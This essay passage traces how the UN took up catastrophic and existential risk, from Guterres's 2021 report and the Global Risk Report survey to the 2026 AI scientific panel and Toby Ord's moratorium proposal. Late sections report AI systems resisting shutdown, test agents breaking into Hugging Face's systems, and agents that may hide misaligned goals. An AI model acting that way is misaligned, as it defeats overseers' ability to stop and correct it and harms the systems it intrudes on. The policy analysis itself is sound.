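Guterres's proposal was much more modest than Ord's institution. In the 2021 United Nations report, he wrote that the world must be ready for "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats" than COVID-19, a point Ord had also pressed. In a section on major risks, he also used the economic argument that where the world fails to provide global public goods, it gets "global public 'bads'". He observed that humanity had gained the power to cause its own extinction at the start of the nuclear age, and that new technology, climate change and diseases from animals were adding to the danger.

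He called for an effort to "better define and identify" extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, but did not want governments to wait for agreed definitions before acting. His examples included another pandemic, a new war, a biological attack, a nuclear event, and technology gone wrong without effective rules. Since nobody could know which would come next, he wanted preparations that would work for any of them.

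He made two practical proposals. One was a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report, which the UN would present to member states every five years, with help from the Futures Lab. The other was the Emergency Platform, which would have no permanent staff or building. A large enough crisis of any type would trigger it automatically, bringing together national leaders, UN agencies, development banks, companies, charities and scientists. Its terms of reference would set in advance how large a crisis had to be, who would take part, where the money would come from and when the Platform would stand down. The participants would practise through regular exercises.

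The Platform was better suited to global catastrophes than to existential ones, because it would start work only after a crisis had begun. It might still have kept a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one. After a nuclear war, for example, a quick agreement on sharing food could determine whether people in distant countries starved. But the Platform could not prevent the war itself, so most prevention would have to happen elsewhere.

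Governments accepted Guterres's account of the risks more readily than his proposals for addressing them. Near the beginning of the Pact for the Future, they wrote of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". This wording is striking for a text that the General Assembly adopted by consensus, and it lists the two kinds of risk as if they were different. But it appears in the introduction, where governments made no commitment to define the terms.

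In Action 54 of the Pact, member states undertook to strengthen the international response to "complex global shocks", meaning events that severely harm a large share of the world's countries and people and affect many sectors at once. Instead of creating the Emergency Platform, they asked the Secretary-General to consider how the UN system could respond better within its existing authority. They also said that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock, although its effects might spread across many sectors. Guterres had wanted preparations for any type of crisis, including a new war. A nuclear war would probably still qualify through its effects on food and trade, but a dangerous conflict that had not yet spread would not.

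### The Global Risk Report

Guterres went ahead with the risk report, which his own officials could produce. The United Nations' *Global Risk Report*, dated 2024, came out in 2025. Its findings come from an online survey that ran from February to May 2024. The Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk at the National University of Singapore led the survey's design and analysed the answers, according to NUS News' *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern*.

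The UN's researchers began with more than 100 risks from over 40 earlier reports and cut the list to 28. They received 1,786 survey responses and discarded 675, mostly because people had left too many questions unanswered or had not consented. The remaining 1,111 respondents came from 136 countries and included 83 representatives of member states, 436 risk experts and 387 people from civil society. Europe and North America supplied 46% of the respondents but have about 14% of the world's people.

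Respondents rated how likely each risk was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, and how severe the harm would be, on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers combined the two ratings into an importance score. Each respondent also rated how well international institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate five randomly assigned risks. The researchers used the term "Global Vulnerabilities" for risks rated both important and poorly prepared for.

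| Risk | Rank for importance (of 28) | Importance | Preparedness (1–7) | Global Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 | No |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 3 | 35.4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Large-scale war | 10 | 32.6 | 4.3 | No |
| Biorisks | 11 | 32.3 | 4.3 | Yes |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 | 4.2 | No |
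| AI and frontier technology | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Space-based event | 28 | 23.4 | 3.6 | No |

Large-scale pollution ranked second. Weapons of mass destruction, which Guterres had used in 2021 to explain human extinction, ranked below inequality and were left off the list of eleven Global Vulnerabilities, so they were not among the UN's priorities in 2025.

This is partly a result of how the survey worked. The scores appear to be likelihood multiplied by severity, since adding two ratings of 7 would give only 14. A respondent who thought an event extremely unlikely but fatal to humanity would give it 1 × 7, or 7, while a serious problem that was already happening could get 7 × 5, or 35. The severity scale also stops at "extremely severe impact", which could describe either a repeat of COVID-19 or extinction. Hale and colleagues had instead asked for unlikely disasters to be taken seriously,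 comparing them to car accidents. The chance of a serious crash on any one drive is well under 1%, but it is still wise to wear a seat belt.

The survey therefore shows what people who deal with the UN worry about, but it does not rank existential risks. It also did not supply the better definitions that Guterres had called for in 2021. The UN's researchers acknowledged in an annex that there is no United Nations definition of global risks. They defined one as an event or condition with "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet". This definition covers both catastrophic and existential risks without distinguishing between them.

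Respondents supported the public-good argument. They named joint action by several governments as the most effective response overall, and weak governance or coordination as the most common barrier. However, the UN recruited many of them from organisations that already work with it, and 86 were its own employees, which weakens this evidence.

Disinformation, the most doubtful of the existential risks in the 2021 report, stood out as the clearest vulnerability. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group of experts that reviewed the handling of COVID-19, described the danger more carefully in *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*. It warned that disinformation, among other problems, amplifies the risk and effects of another pandemic, which makes disinformation a risk factor.

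Guterres promised three things in response to the findings. A task team would immediately begin studying how false information affects the UN's own work, and Dawn's *UN risk report warns world is unprepared for future crises* reported that the communications department had already started. By December 2025, he would complete standard procedures for anticipating and responding to complex global shocks, in line with Action 54. These procedures were meant to serve some of the Platform's functions, but they were instructions for UN staff and could not commit governments to take part. He also promised a second Global Risk Report by December 2026, his last month in office.

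## How AI entered the UN texts

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. This accounts for about 60% of his total risk of 1 in 6. He put pandemics at 1 in 30, and climate change and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 each. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he does not state precisely what he means by "unaligned", so it is unclear whether the figure includes, for example, a dictator who uses an obedient AI to stay in power forever.

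In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord repeated the estimate and said that none of his figures had changed much. He called the picture for AI "mixed". He said language models had been trained on so much human writing that the problem was now making them care about ethics rather than teaching them about it. They were also not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by taking actions. But the largest companies in the world had begun to race each other, and he worried that they would push for riskier releases and resist regulation. His point about agents is less reassuring now, because companies build agents out of language models, as he expected they would be able to.

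Guterres gave AI much less attention in the 2021 United Nations report. He listed it with gene editing as a technology people would have to manage over several lifetimes. He proposed international limits on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. He also suggested that a Global Digital Compact could promote regulation to keep AI "aligned with shared global values". His passage on extreme risks mentioned technology "gone awry" but did not name AI. Few governments were treating AI as urgent when the report was published, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

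### Two meanings of "aligned"

AI researchers usually call a system aligned if it pursues the goals its designers intend. Suppose a hospital trains a scheduling system to shorten its waiting list, and the system does so by cancelling the referrals of patients who would take longest to treat. The system is misaligned, because nobody at the hospital wanted that. A face-recognition system that finds dissidents as the secret police wish is aligned in this sense, although it helps the police violate people's rights.

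Guterres, by contrast, wanted governments to regulate AI so that it would fit values they share. He made the suggestion alongside others about human rights online and accountability for discrimination. His sentence is loosely worded and could even mean that the regulation should fit those values. A government could ban the police system, but banning the hospital system's behaviour would achieve less, because the hospital did not choose that behaviour and may not know how to train it out. Guterres's use of the word "aligned" is therefore poor evidence that he had taken up Ord's main worry.

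Hale and colleagues came closer to the technical sense in the 2023 brief. They wrote that the most worrying existential risks may come from new technologies, and "in particular" from powerful AI systems "not aligned with human values". Alignment with human values is a more demanding standard than doing what the designers want, since designers can have bad intentions.

### Three tests for future generations

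Hale and colleagues set three tests for including a subject in the Declaration: its effects must be lasting, they must be important, and people must have collective control over the choices. They thought few issues pass all three but that new technologies stand out, especially AI and synthetic biology. They gave nuclear weapons as an example of a once-new technology that can already shape the long-term future.

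Internet access, the first issue that Guterres listed for the Compact, makes a useful contrast. If a government connects a rural district in 2040 instead of 2030, people there lose ten years of online schooling and services. The loss is important and the government could have prevented it. But their descendants in 2140 will probably live much as they would have done anyway, so the issue does poorly on the first test. (Not hopelessly, because lost schooling can hold a family back for generations.)

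People might never regain control of an AI system that escaped it, so AI passes the first two tests if such a system is possible. The third test is harder because a few companies make most of the choices, and each can say that a rival will go ahead if it stops. Governments could still control the choice together, since training the largest models takes advanced chips that very few factories can make. But they would have to act before AI escaped human control, and so before they were certain of the danger. Hale and colleagues accepted that warnings about a technology are speculative until it exists, but thought it prudent to take notice of them anyway.

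They proposed that experts assess new technologies for governments as the IPCC assesses climate change. Researchers would combine the best evidence, quantify and compare the most significant trends, and use what forecasters have learned about predicting well. This might require new institutions. They warned that "mere speculation or fanciful guesswork" would not be useful.

The comparison with the IPCC has limits. Anyone can measure the atmosphere, but much of the evidence about the most advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. The IPCC also takes more than five years to complete a full round of reports, and an AI model is out of date long before that. In 2018, Canada and France had already proposed an international AI panel modelled on the IPCC, so the idea was not unique to Ord and his co-authors.

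### From Guterres's warnings to the Compact

Guterres began to speak differently about AI in 2023. That June he told reporters that the loudest warnings came from its developers, and that the world must take these warnings of an existential threat seriously. He was open to an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but pointed out that only member states could create it.

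In July he addressed the Security Council's first meeting on AI. He was alarmed by the possible combination of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons by 2026. He said they would neglect their responsibilities to present and future generations if they failed to address the risks of AI. This linked two of Ord's subjects, AI risk and future generations, but many other people had also linked them by then. In May, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a public statement about extinction.

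In October 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They published an interim report in December and invited comments. One reply, *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, came from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Saad wrote it with assistance from Andreas Mogensen and Jeff Sebo, and thanked nine people, including Ord, for discussion or feedback. The acknowledgment does not show which points, if any, Ord influenced, or whether the advisory body used the submission.

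The advisory body's final report, published in September 2024, was mainly about gaps in representation and access. Its members looked at seven prominent non-UN agreements and initiatives on AI and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. They recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They included loss of human control over autonomous agents among the risks, but did not recommend an agency with powers to inspect and enforce. They thought states might need one later if the risks became more serious.

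Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in the same month. They acknowledged that new technologies create risks for humanity, including some that nobody yet fully understands, and that people must oversee these technologies. But they did not mention extinction or loss of control. Most of their commitments concern internet access, digital skills, data, online safety and human rights. Their main decisions on AI were to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the advisory body had recommended.

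The other Summit texts add little about AI risk. In the Pact for the Future, governments promised to continue talks on autonomous weapons and to keep assessing the risks of military AI. They warned of existential risks in the Pact's introduction but did not link the phrase to AI. In the Declaration on Future Generations, they promised in general terms to harness new technologies and reduce the associated risks.

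### The panel and the dialogue

Settling how the two institutions would work took almost another year. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. Its 40 members write annual reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, plus shorter briefs on emerging issues. They may not deal with military uses, and their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a policy's effects but not tell governments to adopt it. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate.

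Shein (2026) reported in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. They first met on 3 March 2026 and had four months to write their first report.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Security is part of one of its seven subject areas. The others include the economy, human rights, child safety, and uses in health, education and farming. The panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate well, though it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Hale and colleagues had met the same difficulty with their third test.

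According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the report found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. In a statement in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science offers no guarantee against catastrophe from more capable AI, whether it acts by itself or people misuse it. This claim is much weaker than Ord's, because someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 could agree with it.

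The panel was more specific in a September brief about an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel was concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt misaligned goals of their own and hide what they are doing.

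The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The next day, Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reported the panel's warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. The two messages are compatible. A break-in that people stopped is good evidence that agents can pursue goals nobody gave them, but much weaker evidence about whether a future system could resist everyone's attempts to stop it.

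Governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, five days after the preliminary report. At the report's launch, Guterres had told them "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported. But they had designed the Dialogue for discussion, not for negotiating rules. Its co-chairs write non-binding summaries of what governments and others say, which feed into a later review of the Compact. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027 and will draw on the panel's next annual report.

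The panel's independence makes it easier for its members to name loss of control, but it also means that no government has endorsed what they wrote. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This slows the IPCC down and can soften its wording, but it makes the findings harder for governments to disown later. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

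### Why governments prefer to discuss access

Most UN members have no company that could build the most advanced AI. Their immediate worry is that they will lack the computing power, data and skilled people to benefit from it, or that it will work badly in their languages. For a health minister with too few doctors, a tool that reads X-rays may matter more than a risk that experts still dispute. These subjects are also easier to agree on by consensus, since countries can promise to train more people without requiring anything of AI companies in California or Hangzhou.

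The states that could do the most about loss of control have been wary of giving the UN authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

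The American objection to this panel is weak, because forty scientists who may not prescribe policy cannot control anything. The worry makes more sense if the panel is a first step towards binding rules, which some of its supporters want.

At a Security Council meeting in 2023, Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all, and opposed any supranational body to oversee it. China's ambassador spoke directly about loss of control at the same meeting, and said that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. But the General Assembly resolution on AI that China led in 2024, which gained more than 140 co-sponsors, was about helping developing countries build their own capacity.

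The two emphases overlap. Countries that build no advanced AI would still suffer if someone else's system escaped control, and they currently have almost no say in whether anyone builds such a system. The demand for representation is therefore partly a demand for a say over catastrophic risk, even if few delegations put it that way.

### What Ord has said since 2024

In his February 2024 talk, Ord said that the UN had "started to explicitly focus on existential risks as a major global priority". This was generous, since Guterres had raised the subject but governments had not yet adopted the Pact. Ord expected existential security to come over decades, through international norms first and then treaties. He also suggested that national or international rules might outlaw advanced AI agents while allowing other advanced systems.

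By 2026 Ord was arguing for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Wiblin (2026) interviewed him for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* on 2 July, four days before the Geneva dialogue opened. Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause ends automatically, whereas a moratorium lasts until people decide to lift it. He has not settled where the line should be, but it could be a ceiling on capability, a limit on how fast capability grows each year, or a cap on the computing power that companies use to automate AI research.

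He thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to this. If AI improves gradually, leaders will see the danger in existing systems and will not have to accept an abstract argument. He also thinks racing to superintelligence is a poor alternative, because a country that expects its rival to neutralise its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to strike first.

The main obstacle is verification. Ord's favourite precedent comes from the Cold War, when bombers were sawn in half and left on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. He suggests that both countries could destroy matching numbers of AI chips in a similar way, or allow inspections and use chips that report their location. The comparison works for chips, which inspectors can count, but less well for AI as a whole, because trained models can be copied in secret and researchers keep finding ways to get more out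 of the same chips.

Wiblin's summary also covers ways a moratorium could backfire. Computing power might pile up while it lasted, leaving many developers just below the limit and ready to race when it ended. To prevent this, Ord would extend the restrictions to the few companies that make chipmaking equipment. He defines transformative AI as AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the speed of scientific progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, which would leave time for a treaty, but he could not rule out its arriving within nine months.

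The negotiations Ord proposes would mainly involve the United States and China, and nothing in the interview summary connects his plan to the UN. But he also holds that neither Silicon Valley nor the West should decide for everyone, and that superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. The two countries have just over a fifth of the world's people. They could agree on a ban alone, but by Ord's standard they would need to consult far more people before lifting it.
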